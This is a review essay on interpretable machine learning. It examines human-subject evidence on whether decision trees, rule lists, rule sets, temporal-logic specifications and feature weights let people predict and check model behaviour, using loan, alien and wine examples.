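# Do Readable Rules Make AI Models Understandable to People? Evidence from Decision Trees, Rule Lists and Formal Specifications

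## What would it take for a written rule to make a model understandable?

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of AI research that tries to build models people can follow. A model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a robot's surroundings, into an output, such as a loan decision or the robot's next move. It usually learns how to do this from data. Neural networks use a very large number of parameters, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a single parameter. Other methods learn something a person can write out on paper, such as a tree of questions, some if-then rules or a formula in logic. Researchers commonly call these models interpretable, often only because they can be written out. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) describe this argument as applied to formal specifications, which are statements in a logical language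 of what a system may or must do. The argument is that every symbol has a fixed meaning, so a specification "can always be expressed in natural language".

*A Clustering and Demotion Based Algorithm for Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2021) translates learned logic rules into English. The rules classify breast tumours as benign or malignant. A programmer supplies an English phrase for each term, and a translator combines the phrases into sentences. According to one of these sentences, a tumour is malignant if its clump thickness is above 3 and at most 4, unless abnormal conditions 1 and 2 apply. The English is fine, but to use the sentence a reader has to look up the two abnormal conditions, which are further rules.

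The claim under test, then, is that a model is interpretable if someone can state its behaviour in words or symbols.

### Where the claim comes from

In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, who worked on programs that learn rules from examples, set out an early standard called the "comprehensibility postulate". It held that these programs should produce symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert would produce from the same observations, and that a reader should be able to put each component directly into natural language. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) point out that Michalski thought the postulate crucial, but later researchers rarely did more to meet it than keep their models small. By 2018, the conventional wisdom was that rules are easier to interpret than other models, and short rules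 easier than long ones.

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, set out three criteria for machine learning. The weak criterion requires only that a program predict better as it gets more data. The strong criterion adds that the program must express what it has learned, though accounts of the required form differ slightly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says the form must be explicit and symbolic. According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), Michie required a form that humans can comprehend, and assumed it would be symbolic. The difference matters because we can see at a glance whether the output is symbolic, but people might still be unable to understand it. The ultra-strong criterion tests their understanding by requiring the program to teach its rule to a person, who must then perform better than someone who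 studied the data alone.

The third ancestor is "simulatability", from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton suggests that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time, but concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. Lipton also notes that simulatability may divide into two kinds, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work needed for one prediction, since the first can grow much faster than the second. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten, so a person could follow any single case through the tree without having all of it in mind.

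Researchers still use "simulatability" both for a property they judge without testing people and for one they measure in experiments. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to make them simulatable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures simulatability by how well people predict a model's outputs from its explanations.

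Researchers have almost always relied on their own judgment that formal specifications are interpretable, without testing them on other people. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that paired temporal logic, a family of languages explained below, with words such as "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed people could interpret the specifications. Only three cited any social-science work in support, and none included a test of whether anyone other than its own authors could interpret a specification.

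### One loan model, written five ways

Suppose a bank's model uses three facts about an applicant: whether they missed a payment in the past year, whether they have a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if they do not), and what they earn. Here is the model as a decision tree, which reaches its output through a branching series of questions about the input.

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
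├─ yes: Has a guarantor?
│        ├─ yes: approve
│        └─ no:  refuse
└─ no:  Earns at least 30,000 a year?
         ├─ yes: approve
         └─ no:  refuse
```

A rule list puts the same model into if-then rules that the reader takes in order, each applying only if all the earlier ones failed:

1. If the applicant missed a payment and has a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment, refuse.
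3. Otherwise, if the applicant earns at least 30,000, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The order of the rules affects what each one means. Read alone, Rule 3 appears to approve everyone who earns at least 30,000, but an earlier rule rejects an applicant who earns 50,000, missed a payment and has no guarantor.

In a rule set, which some researchers call a decision set, each rule carries all its own conditions, so that a reader can take any one alone and in any order:

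- If the applicant missed a payment and has a guarantor, approve.
- If the applicant missed a payment and has no guarantor, refuse.
- If the applicant missed no payment and earns at least 30,000, approve.
- If the applicant missed no payment and earns less than 30,000, refuse.

The drawback of a rule set is repetition. Its writer must also make sure that no two rules give the same applicant different answers, or say which rule takes precedence.

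As a logical formula, with ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and ↔ for "exactly when", the model fits on one line:

```
approve ↔ (missed ∧ guarantor) ∨ (¬missed ∧ income ≥ 30,000)
```

In English, the rule would be "Applicants who missed a payment in the past year get the loan if they have a guarantor, and not otherwise. Everyone else gets it if they earn at least 30,000 a year, and not otherwise." Most writers would leave out both instances of "not otherwise" and expect readers to infer them.

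Three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of applicant, and a reader can confirm in a few minutes that all five versions approve the same four. They therefore also share less obvious consequences. For example, they all approve an applicant who has no income and missed a payment last month, as long as somebody acts as guarantor, although no line above mentions such an applicant.

### Rules about time

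The loan model makes a single decision, but a robot acts repeatedly, so a useful rule for a robot has to cover a whole trajectory, meaning one complete run of the system, step by step. Temporal logic is a logical language for writing such rules. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes facts that are true or false at each step. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities, such as distance or speed, and can put time limits on them.

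Hurley and colleagues use a small game in which a robot on a grid must reach a target within 30 steps and never come within one square of its opponents, who stand still. With a flag for the target, an STL sentence for that is:

```
F[0,30](distance to flag < 1)  ∧  G[0,30](distance to nearest opponent > 1)
```

F stands for "finally", usually read as "eventually", and means that the condition in its brackets must hold at one or more steps from 0 to 30. G stands for "globally", or "always", and means that its condition must hold at every step in that span. In English, the formula means that the robot is on the flag at some step from 0 to 30 and is more than one square away from the nearest opponent at every step from 0 to 30. Either operator can be defined using the other, since "eventually p" is the same as "not always not-p". One step where the condition is false is enough to show that a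 G has failed, but to show that an F has failed, someone has to find its condition false at all 31 steps.

Operators can also be nested, and their order changes the meaning. In LTL, GF(at flag) means the robot keeps returning to the flag forever, while FG(at flag) means it eventually reaches the flag and stays there.

Published formulas are harder to read than the flag sentence. Siu and colleagues quote one that a learning method produced from data, and they call it a simple case. It has the same form as the loan formula, (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where φ₁ is G[470,491](z < 1.69), φ₂ is G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ is F[473,491](y < 10.54). Its mechanical translation is that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y must stay at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490; otherwise, y must be below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. Siu and colleagues grant that such formulas can be translated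 directly into natural language, but they ask how well people, and which people, can predict a system's behaviour from them.

### What a person who understands a rule can do

Testing whether a written rule makes a model understandable requires tasks that a person can pass or fail. The tasks researchers use get harder roughly as the answer depends on more of the rule.

The least demanding task is to restate the rule in other words or another format. For example, a person can turn the loan tree into the English paragraph branch by branch, without thinking about any applicant.

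The next test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) specify that the person must predict the model's output whether or not it is correct. Someone who correctly predicts that the bank's model will refuse an excellent customer therefore passes. Checking a single output is a similar task. In the version that Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) use in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, people see a rule, an input and a suggested output, and say whether the three are consistent. Lage and colleagues call this "verification", a word used in a different sense below. For a yes-or-no decision, it amounts to forward simulation followed by a comparison with the suggested output.

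Counterfactual questions ask either how the output changes if the input changes, or what change to the input would alter the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the second kind. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), instead edit the input themselves and ask people to predict the new output, because that is easier to run at scale than collecting creative answers. The refused applicant earns 50,000, missed a payment and has no guarantor. A person can answer "Would 80,000 a year help?" with another forward simulation. To answer "What would help?", they have to search the rule for changes that would reverse the refusal. Either a guarantor or a clean payment record would do so, but no increase in salary would.

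Validation is the hardest of these tasks. It means checking that the specification itself guarantees what people want, so that they would accept every trajectory it allows. It is easy to confuse with verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, that is, that it produces only trajectories the specification allows. Hurley and colleagues take the distinction from a software engineering standard and note that some definitions differ. Engineers can often verify a system by computer, through simulation or even mathematical proof, but validation needs someone who knows what people want.

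If we deleted the G half of the flag sentence, a computer might still prove that the robot always reaches the flag within 30 steps, but the robot could brush past an opponent on the way. The proof would be sound even though the specification was wrong. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in carrying them out.

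Siu and colleagues use a strict form of this test. In their capture-the-flag game, a specification is valid if and only if every motion plan that satisfies it wins. They sensibly count a specification that no plan can satisfy as invalid, since it would otherwise pass just because there is no plan that could lose. The same test can be applied to the loan rule. If the bank wants never to lend to people with no income, the rule fails because it approves the applicant with the guarantor. Finding that applicant is harder than applying the rule to someone already at the counter, because the reader has to think of a case nobody supplied.

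### Three questions in one word

"Interpretable" can refer to success at any of these tasks, or at none of them. The word conflates at least three questions: whether people can read the rule, whether they can use or check it, and whether it is true of the model.

Fürnkranz and colleagues have already divided the meaning of the word somewhat differently. They separate whether a user can comprehend what a model encodes, whether the model agrees with what the user already knows, and whether it serves its purpose. A model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to comprehend but conflicts with what users know. "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is easy to comprehend and agrees with what users know, but it is a poor weather forecast. They measure comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make when applying a model to new cases, which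 covers the part of the second question here about using a rule, but not the part about checking everything the rule allows.

A rule can also agree with what people already know and still be false of the model. If the loan tree is the bank's model, it describes that model exactly. But people also write rules about models that work in some other way. A surrogate model is a simple, readable model built to imitate a complex one, and its fidelity, meaning how often the two agree, can be below 100%. Language models explain themselves in fluent English, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that such explanations can persuade without representing the real basis of a conclusion. Suppose the bank runs a neural network, and the tree is a surrogate that agrees with it on nine applicants in ten. An applicant could read the tree easily, apply it correctly and find its answer reasonable, yet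 get a different decision from the network.

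## Can people apply a written rule to a single case, and does its format matter?

People who are comfortable with simple logic can usually apply a written rule to one case correctly, though they slow down as the rule grows. Format matters too. Rule lists did badly against both rule sets and trees, but no format has been best for every kind of question.

### Rules about alien food and medicine

Lage and colleagues, whose consistency task came up in the last section, ran the most detailed experiments on this question, testing which kinds of complexity make a rule set hard to use. Researchers can program a learning method to avoid long or overlapping rules, but a model that is too simple may fit the data badly, so it helps to know which kinds of complexity cause readers trouble.

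The researchers told participants that a machine learning system had studied some aliens. In half of the experiments it had learned which foods each alien likes in various settings, and in the other half which drugs treat each alien's symptoms. Because the aliens were fictional, participants could only get their answers from the rules. According to one rule, an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. A dictionary on the screen listed the foods in each category. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, in the style of machine-learned rules. Each question gave three facts about a new alien, and the answer depended on all three.

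Every participant did three tasks. In forward simulation, they chose a food or drug that fitted the rules. In the checking task, they judged whether a suggested food or drug fitted. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether the verdict on the suggestion would change if one fact were different, for example if the alien were anxious instead of hoarse.

The researchers ran six experiments, testing three kinds of complexity once with food and once with medicine. The first pair varied the size of the rule set, from two lines to ten, and the number of terms in each rule's output, either two or five. The second pair varied the number of intermediate concepts (combinations of facts that recur in the rules) from one to five. The researchers either gave each concept a name on its own line or wrote it out in full wherever it occurred. The third pair varied how many times the facts about the alien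 appeared in the rules.

Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each experiment, 900 in all, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They told them to put accuracy first and speed second. Here is what each change added to the average response time, in seconds, counting correct answers only:

| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
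| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more appearance of the facts | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Readers therefore took eight or nine seconds longer with ten lines than with two. The effect of repeating facts was too small to tell apart from chance. Lage and colleagues write that extra lines and terms had a statistically significant effect only in the food experiment, but the p-values they print indicate the reverse. For lines, the p-value is about 0.00001 with medicine and 0.003 with food, and the second is too high to be significant after their correction for running many tests. This discrepancy matters little because the estimates are so similar in the two settings.

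A new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. That ratio probably doesn't hold in general, because the researchers made every concept necessary for the answer so that nobody could skim for the relevant one, while readers could skip many of the extra lines at a glance.

### Why names slowed readers down

Naming a combination of conditions slowed readers down, though Lage and colleagues had expected it to save time. Suppose the bank calls an applicant "backed" if they missed a payment and have a guarantor, and then writes "If the applicant is backed, approve." The rule is shorter, but the reader has to find the definition, apply it, and return to the rule. The researchers suggest that the extra lines may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

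The same group had seen this in an earlier study that used only the checking task, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Participants seemed to prefer one complex line to several simpler ones that each defined a concept for the next. In one example, an alien counts as "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing.

That example suggests another reason. Both papers borrow the idea of a concept from the psychologist George Miller, who argued that people can hold about seven items in mind but that each item can be complex. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA because the reader already knows the three agencies. Nobody already knows that coughing is windy, and each named concept in Lage and colleagues' experiments appeared only twice in the rules, so readers had little chance to benefit from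 learning it. A doctor already knows what "hypertensive" means, and should benefit much more from reading it in place of a range of blood pressures. Lage and colleagues call for repeating the test with familiar concepts, and cite a 2016 experiment in which recognisable concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

The finding is therefore a reason to avoid ad hoc definitions, which learned rules often contain. The tumour rule in the last section has two of them, "abnormal condition 1" and "abnormal condition 2".

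### Changing one fact is harder than applying the rule

None of the added complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked participants to put accuracy first, so people took longer on harder rule sets instead of making more mistakes. In their pilot studies, time limits made accuracy much worse.

The type of question did affect accuracy. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than forward simulation questions, and they got them wrong more often in all six experiments. In the two experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter and a fifth of the odds for simulation. In the other four, they were about a third to two thirds, and the difference was not statistically significant in one of those four.

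These figures may understate how hard the counterfactual questions were, because each had two possible answers and a guess would be right half the time, while in simulation people had to tick the right categories from a list. Counterfactual questions were probably harder because each one contains two simulations. The reader has to work out whether the suggestion fits the original alien, do the same for the changed one, and compare the results. The checking task took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation but less time than the counterfactual task, which makes sense if people first worked out the answer and then compared it with the suggestion.

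Even so, this was the easier of the two kinds of counterfactual question, because the researchers chose which fact to change.

### Who could do the tasks at all

Lage and colleagues analysed the answers of only 367 of the 900 people. Before the experiment, everyone did a tutorial and three practice questions, one for each task, and those who made a mistake got a second set of three. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't get all three questions right in either set. They also excluded six people who took more than five minutes over a single question.

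The two published versions of the study explain these losses differently. The longer report says that the practice questions filtered out the many people who were rushing through to collect their payment. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the conference version, says instead that the tasks were probably hard for laypeople because they were designed with expert users in mind. The data cannot show which explanation accounts for most of the losses. If it was carelessness, the missing people's absence does little harm, but if most of them tried and failed, more than half of the public may be unable to use a short rule set reliably after a brief tutorial.

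The filter must also have removed some people who understood the rules fairly well. Someone with an 80% chance of getting each practice question right would still fail both sets about a quarter of the time. The good results come from people who had already shown they could do the tasks, most of whom had a university degree. The study therefore supports a claim about what makes rules slower for capable readers to use, but provides much less evidence about how many readers are capable.

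### The hidden conditions in a rule list

All of these experiments used rule sets. In a rule list, as the bank's Rule 3 showed, every rule after the first has an extra condition that nobody writes down, which is that none of the rules above it applied. Here are the later rules of the bank's list with that condition put back:

```
Rule 2:  NOT (missed AND guarantor)
         AND missed                                → refuse

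Rule 3:  NOT (missed AND guarantor)
         AND NOT missed
         AND earns at least 30,000                 → approve

Rule 4:  NOT (missed AND guarantor)
         AND NOT missed
         AND NOT (earns at least 30,000)           → refuse
```

A reader who checks one applicant from the top of the list doesn't need to think about this, because they reach Rule 3 only after finding that Rules 1 and 2 don't apply. They do need to think about it if asked which applicants the bank refuses. The bank refuses applicants under Rules 2 and 4, which are printed as "applicants who missed a payment" and "everyone else". Read literally, these cover everybody. To answer correctly, the reader has to add the opposite of each earlier rule's condition and simplify the result.

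*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) tested how well people cope with this. It compared a rule set, learned by the paper's new method, with a rule list that an existing method had learned from the same medical records. Both models sorted patients by disease. The participants were 47 Stanford students on a data mining course who already knew how if-then-else rules work, and each saw only one of the two models.

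Each student answered ten true-or-false questions and two written questions. A typical true-or-false question listed a few facts about a patient, such as a respiratory illness and a smoking habit, and asked whether these were enough to be sure of lung cancer. For the written questions, students described all the patients the model would assign to a given disease. Two people marked each description, and the researchers dropped the roughly one in ten on which the markers disagreed.

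| | Rule set | Rule list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The most common mistake with the list was to forget the conditions that earlier rules impose. Students mostly described both the list and the rule set as a collection of separate conditions that each lead to the disease. That description is correct only for the rule set, but little on the page shows this, since each line of the list looks like a complete rule.

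The two models came from different methods and did not contain the same rules, so the study compares two models as well as two formats. The times and lengths for the rule list also rest on very few answers. If about half the students saw the list, they wrote fewer than fifty descriptions, and 17% of those is about eight. A correct description of a list also has to be longer, because it must spell out what the list leaves implicit. None of this is likely to explain a gap as wide as 81% against 17%.

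The rules in these sets do not fully stand alone either. If no rule applies to a patient, the model gives a default answer, and if rules for different diseases apply, it needs a tie-break. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, while another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a body mass index above that threshold fits both. Their method is designed to keep such overlaps rare, but in their data the default or the tie-break still decided between 14% and 22% of cases. In those cases, someone who read only one rule, even correctly, could get the model's answer wrong.

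This bears on Lage and colleagues' suggestion that researchers should worry less about overlap, since repeating the same facts in several rules hardly slowed anyone down. But the alien experiments did not test cases in which two rules apply and disagree, and the reader needs a further rule to choose between them.

### A big tree against a short list

In a decision tree, each outcome also depends on earlier questions, but the path to an outcome shows every condition an applicant must meet to reach it. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, compared a tree with a rule list. Both were surrogates for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted patients' risk of diabetes. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning each answered five questions about each surrogate.

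The tree had 31 nodes, which means 15 questions and 16 outcomes. The list was much shorter. In slightly simplified wording, it ran:

1. Under 41: low risk.
2. Otherwise, takes the painkiller tramadol: high risk.
3. Otherwise, takes the arthritis drug etodolac: low risk.
4. Otherwise, has high cholesterol and smokes: high risk.
5. Otherwise, has high blood pressure: high risk.
6. Otherwise, under 53: low risk.
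7. Otherwise, has restless legs syndrome: low risk.
8. Otherwise, does not have high cholesterol: low risk.
9. Otherwise: high risk.

The students did at least as well with the tree as with the list, despite the tree's size, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The widest gap that Bastani and colleagues report came from a question about what else must be known to classify patients aged 41 to 52 who take the arthritis drug. With the list, the only other fact needed is whether they also take tramadol. Rule 2 puts them at high risk if they do, and Rule 3 puts them at low risk if they do not, so the later rules never apply to them. On this question, 65% of the students answered correctly, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree.

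Bastani and colleagues had to adapt each question to the model it was about, so differences in wording or answer choices may explain some of the gap. But the result fits what Lakkaraju and colleagues saw, in that both groups of students had trouble working out which rules in a list affect which others. It also counts against judging readability by length alone, since the nine-line list should then have done much better.

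In a second comparison, on a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, Bastani and colleagues tested a 15-node tree against what they call a decision set and found no significant difference over three questions. But the decision set was a rule list with the "otherwise" left out, because students were instructed to use the topmost rule if several applied. In one question, the cart's speed matched a rule for going left and its position matched a later rule for going right, so students needed the order of the rules to answer. Neither half of the study compares a tree with rules that a person can read in any order, so the result doesn't show that trees and rule sets are equally easy to read.

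### Prose and tables

The English version of the bank's rule in the last section was a paragraph, which is how most people meet rules in daily life, for example in tax guidance or insurance policies. Psychologists were looking for better formats long before machine learning researchers took an interest. In 1973, Wright and Reid published a study of alternatives to prose for presenting outcomes that depend on complex conditions. Later work on public documents found that people could follow complicated if-then instructions more easily as lists or flow charts than as prose, at least in some circumstances. Researchers suspected that prose was harder to follow because of "or", negation, nested conditions, and punctuation that leaves it unclear which conditions belong together.

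Lage and colleagues also had the impression from their pilot studies that rule sets were easier to follow as separate lines than as paragraphs, so they used lines in all six experiments. They give no figures for this comparison, and the format was more a design choice than a finding. They also coloured the conditions blue and the outputs orange, which helped people find the relevant rule.

Separate lines do not remove every ambiguity. One printed rule in the study begins "calm or nodding and sunny". Under the study's convention, this covers any calm alien, along with nodding aliens when it is sunny. Many readers would instead think it must be sunny for both calm and nodding aliens. A tree could not be misread this way, because it would have to test one fact at a time.

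Tables are the other traditional format. Here is the bank's rule as a decision table:

| Missed a payment? | Has a guarantor? | Earns at least 30,000? | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Approve |
| Yes | No | Either | Refuse |
| No | Either | Yes | Approve |
| No | Either | No | Refuse |

The evidence on tables and trees is mixed. Lage and colleagues cite two studies. In a 1992 study by Subramanian and others, people preferred trees to tables. In a 2011 study on credit scoring by Huysmans and others, people preferred tables to the alternatives and were more accurate with them. The answer must depend partly on the table's size. The bank's table has four rows, but a table for the diabetes list would need 192 if every combination of three age bands and six yes-or-no facts had its own row. Merging rows would shorten it, as the word "either" does above, but someone has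 to work out which rows can be merged.

### Looking up a case and looking up an outcome

The results are more consistent when we separate predicting what the model will do with a given case from identifying which cases lead to a given outcome.

A decision tree is one of the easiest formats to apply to a single case. The reader answers the question at the top, follows the matching branch, and ignores the rest. A balanced tree with 16 outcomes needs only four answers. A rule list is also read from the top, but it can take longer, and the most ordinary cases may take the longest. For example, to find that a healthy 60-year-old is at low risk of diabetes, a reader of the list above must check seven rules that don't apply before reaching the eighth, which does.

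For the second, the reader starts from the decision and looks for the conditions that lead to it. To find everyone the bank refuses, they scan the last column of the table and copy out two rows, or pick two rules from the rule set. With the tree, they have to find both refusals and trace each path back to the top, which takes a little more work but no new reasoning. Only with the list do they have to work out conditions that are not written on the same line as the refusal.

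Lakkaraju and colleagues' results fit this account well, because the same students answered both kinds of question about the same models. Accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with the rule set than with the list on the true-or-false questions, which started from facts about a patient, and 64 points higher on the written descriptions, which started from the disease. Guessing must explain some of that difference, since a guess is often right on a true-or-false question and almost never in a written answer. Still, students got 82% of the true-or-false questions right with the list, so they clearly understood how lists work but had trouble working backwards from the disease to the facts about a patient.

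Some questions are harder still because they need both searches. Bastani and colleagues asked which patients a hospital should help to quit smoking if it wants to reduce diabetes risk according to the list. Smoking appears only in Rule 4, together with high cholesterol, and the best of the three answers was patients over 41 with high cholesterol. That is only roughly right. If a smoker with high cholesterol and high blood pressure quits, Rule 5 still puts them at high risk. Rule 9 does the same if they are 53 or over, with normal blood pressure and no restless legs. So according to the list, quitting helps only patients who take neither drug, do not have high blood pressure, and are either under 53 or have restless legs. Working this out requires reading the rules above Rule 4 to see who reaches it, and the rules below it to see where people go when it no longer applies. The students did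 not have to do either, because they chose from three ready-made answers.

### Fifty people and a Pac-Man tree

A recent study shows that a person can pass a test of forward simulation with little understanding. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a neural network to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and built a decision tree to imitate it. They gave 50 people the tree and some states of the game, and asked which action the tree would choose. Each person answered four questions and rated how much they trusted the tree.

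The tree's rules use 16 numbers that another network computes from the screen, rather than referring to ghosts or pellets. In Qian and colleagues' example, feature 13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0, which is less than 1.97, so they go left. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is less than 20.08, so they go left again and reach action 7. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow these steps, but doing so doesn't tell them why Ms. Pac-Man moved. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning.

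They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the evidence is thin. They chart the answers, response times and trust ratings but don't state overall accuracy in the text. They also didn't compare the tree with a second format, and although they built surrogates that use weights instead of rules, they did not test those on people. The questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, whereas the printed tree starts with feature 13 and a threshold below 1, so participants may well have been working from a different tree.

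The same paper's trees for a spacecraft-landing game are a better candidate for a test, because their features are physical quantities such as height, speed and angle. The first question in one tree is whether the craft is descending faster than a certain speed, and the instruction for a craft that is falling fast and barely rotating is to fire the main engine. A reader could follow that path as mechanically as the Pac-Man one, but could also notice if the advice was bad.

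## Do rules help people predict a model better than feature weights do?

The main alternative to a written rule is a weighted sum. The model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds the products. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) gives the example of a house-price model with a weight of $17,000 for bathrooms, so two bathrooms add $34,000 to the price. For a yes-or-no decision, the output is yes if the total is above zero.

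Researchers who compared rules with feature weights have disagreed about which is better. In the most detailed comparison, people did better with weights on one dataset and with rules on another. They did much worse with rules once they had to remember them.

### One wine, two formats

Suppose a model sorts wines into Type 1 and Type 2. A certain wine has 12% alcohol, 0.4 grams per litre of acetic acid (its "vinegar taint") and 0.8 grams per litre of sulphates. With a decision tree, the reader might follow this path:

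```
Alcohol above 11?             12   → yes
Vinegar taint below 0.56?     0.4  → yes
Sulphates above 0.5?          0.8  → yes → Type 2
```

With some made-up weights, the same prediction might look like this:

```
Alcohol            12  ×    2  =   24
Vinegar taint     0.4  ×  −10  =   −4
Sulphates         0.8  ×    5  =    4
Fixed adjustment                  −22
Total                               2  → above zero, so Type 2
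```

The tree takes three comparisons and no arithmetic. The sum takes more work, but it also shows how much each measurement counted and how close the decision was. In the sum, one measurement can also make up for another. At 10.5% alcohol the total falls to −1, which makes the wine Type 1, but cutting the vinegar taint to 0.2 brings the total back up to 1. In the tree, a wine with 10.5% alcohol takes the other branch at the first question, which leads to different questions.

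Some rules, such as the bank's loan rule, cannot be written as a weighted sum, because a feature's weight must be the same in every case. An applicant who earns 50,000 and has no guarantor gets the loan only if they have not missed a payment, so the weight for a missed payment would have to be negative. An applicant who earns 20,000 and has a guarantor gets the loan only if they have missed a payment, so the same weight would have to be positive.

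### Three earlier comparisons

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) found that rules helped people predict a model better than feature weights did. An anchor is a short rule that explains one prediction by giving conditions that are nearly always enough to produce it. For a model that judges whether a review is positive, one anchor was that a text containing both "not" and "bad" is almost always rated "positive", whatever the other words are. The researchers compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around a single case.

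Twenty-six students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course saw one or two explanations and then predicted a model's output on new cases. One model estimated whether a person earns more than $50,000, another whether a released prisoner would be rearrested, and a third answered questions about a picture. The students could answer "I don't know" and were told to predict only if they were very confident. After seeing one anchor, which is a rule, they got 93% to 100% of their predictions right, depending on the task, compared with 58% to 98% after one LIME explanation, which gives feature weights. Predictions with an anchor also took a third to two thirds as long as those with LIME.

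But the students with anchors made far fewer predictions. On the income task, after one anchor, they predicted 43% of the cases and got all of those right. After one LIME explanation, they predicted 89% of the cases and got 68% of those right, which is about 61% of all cases. Counted as a share of all cases, students made more correct predictions with LIME in all six comparisons that Ribeiro and colleagues made. If the students had tossed a coin instead of saying "I don't know", they would have done better with anchors in two of the four comparisons on income and rearrest, and better with LIME in the other two. So which method is better depends on how much worse a wrong prediction is than none. People can easily see whether an anchor applies to a new case, which is an advantage if mistakes do a lot of harm.

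In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal measured how accurately people predicted a model's output before and after seeing explanations. They required an answer to every question and chose cases on which the model was right only half the time, so that nobody could do well by guessing the true answer. Thirty-two undergraduates took 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers, covering five kinds of explanation. On income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of 71% (p = 0.014), while anchors raised it by 5 points, which was not significant. On film reviews, neither raised it by even 2 points.

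This is weak evidence that weights are better than rules. The study had ten combinations of explanation and dataset, so each figure comes from about four tests, and the LIME result would not be statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains on income data also overlap substantially, at roughly 2 to 20 points for LIME and −4 to 14 for anchors.

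An anchor gives conditions that are enough for an output, but it doesn't cover what happens without them. One of the film reviews shows this weakness. The anchor for a positive review was the single word "bittersweet". When an edited version replaced that word with "teary", the output changed, but readers could not have predicted this from the anchor because it no longer applied.

Students' opinions of the explanations were little help in choosing between them. In the anchor study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and found no sign that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions.

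The third study was much larger, and people did clearly better with rules. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) analysed answers from 930 people, who worked out a model's output for one input and then for a slightly changed one. With a decision tree, 77% got the first question right and 77% got the second right. With a weighted sum, the figures were 64% and 62%. Guessing would give 50% on either question.

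However, the worksheet for the weighted sum was harder than necessary. After adding up the products, people had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. The result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so this step only added a chance to make a mistake. On the first question, 60% also got the right answer for a small neural network by filling in several worksheets of the same kind. Few people would call a neural network readable, so the test seems to have measured mainly whether people could follow instructions for a calculation.

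### Reading a rule and remembering it

These studies also differed in whether people could look at the explanation while they made predictions. Slack and colleagues kept the tree on the screen. In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, students had to put the explained examples away before predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

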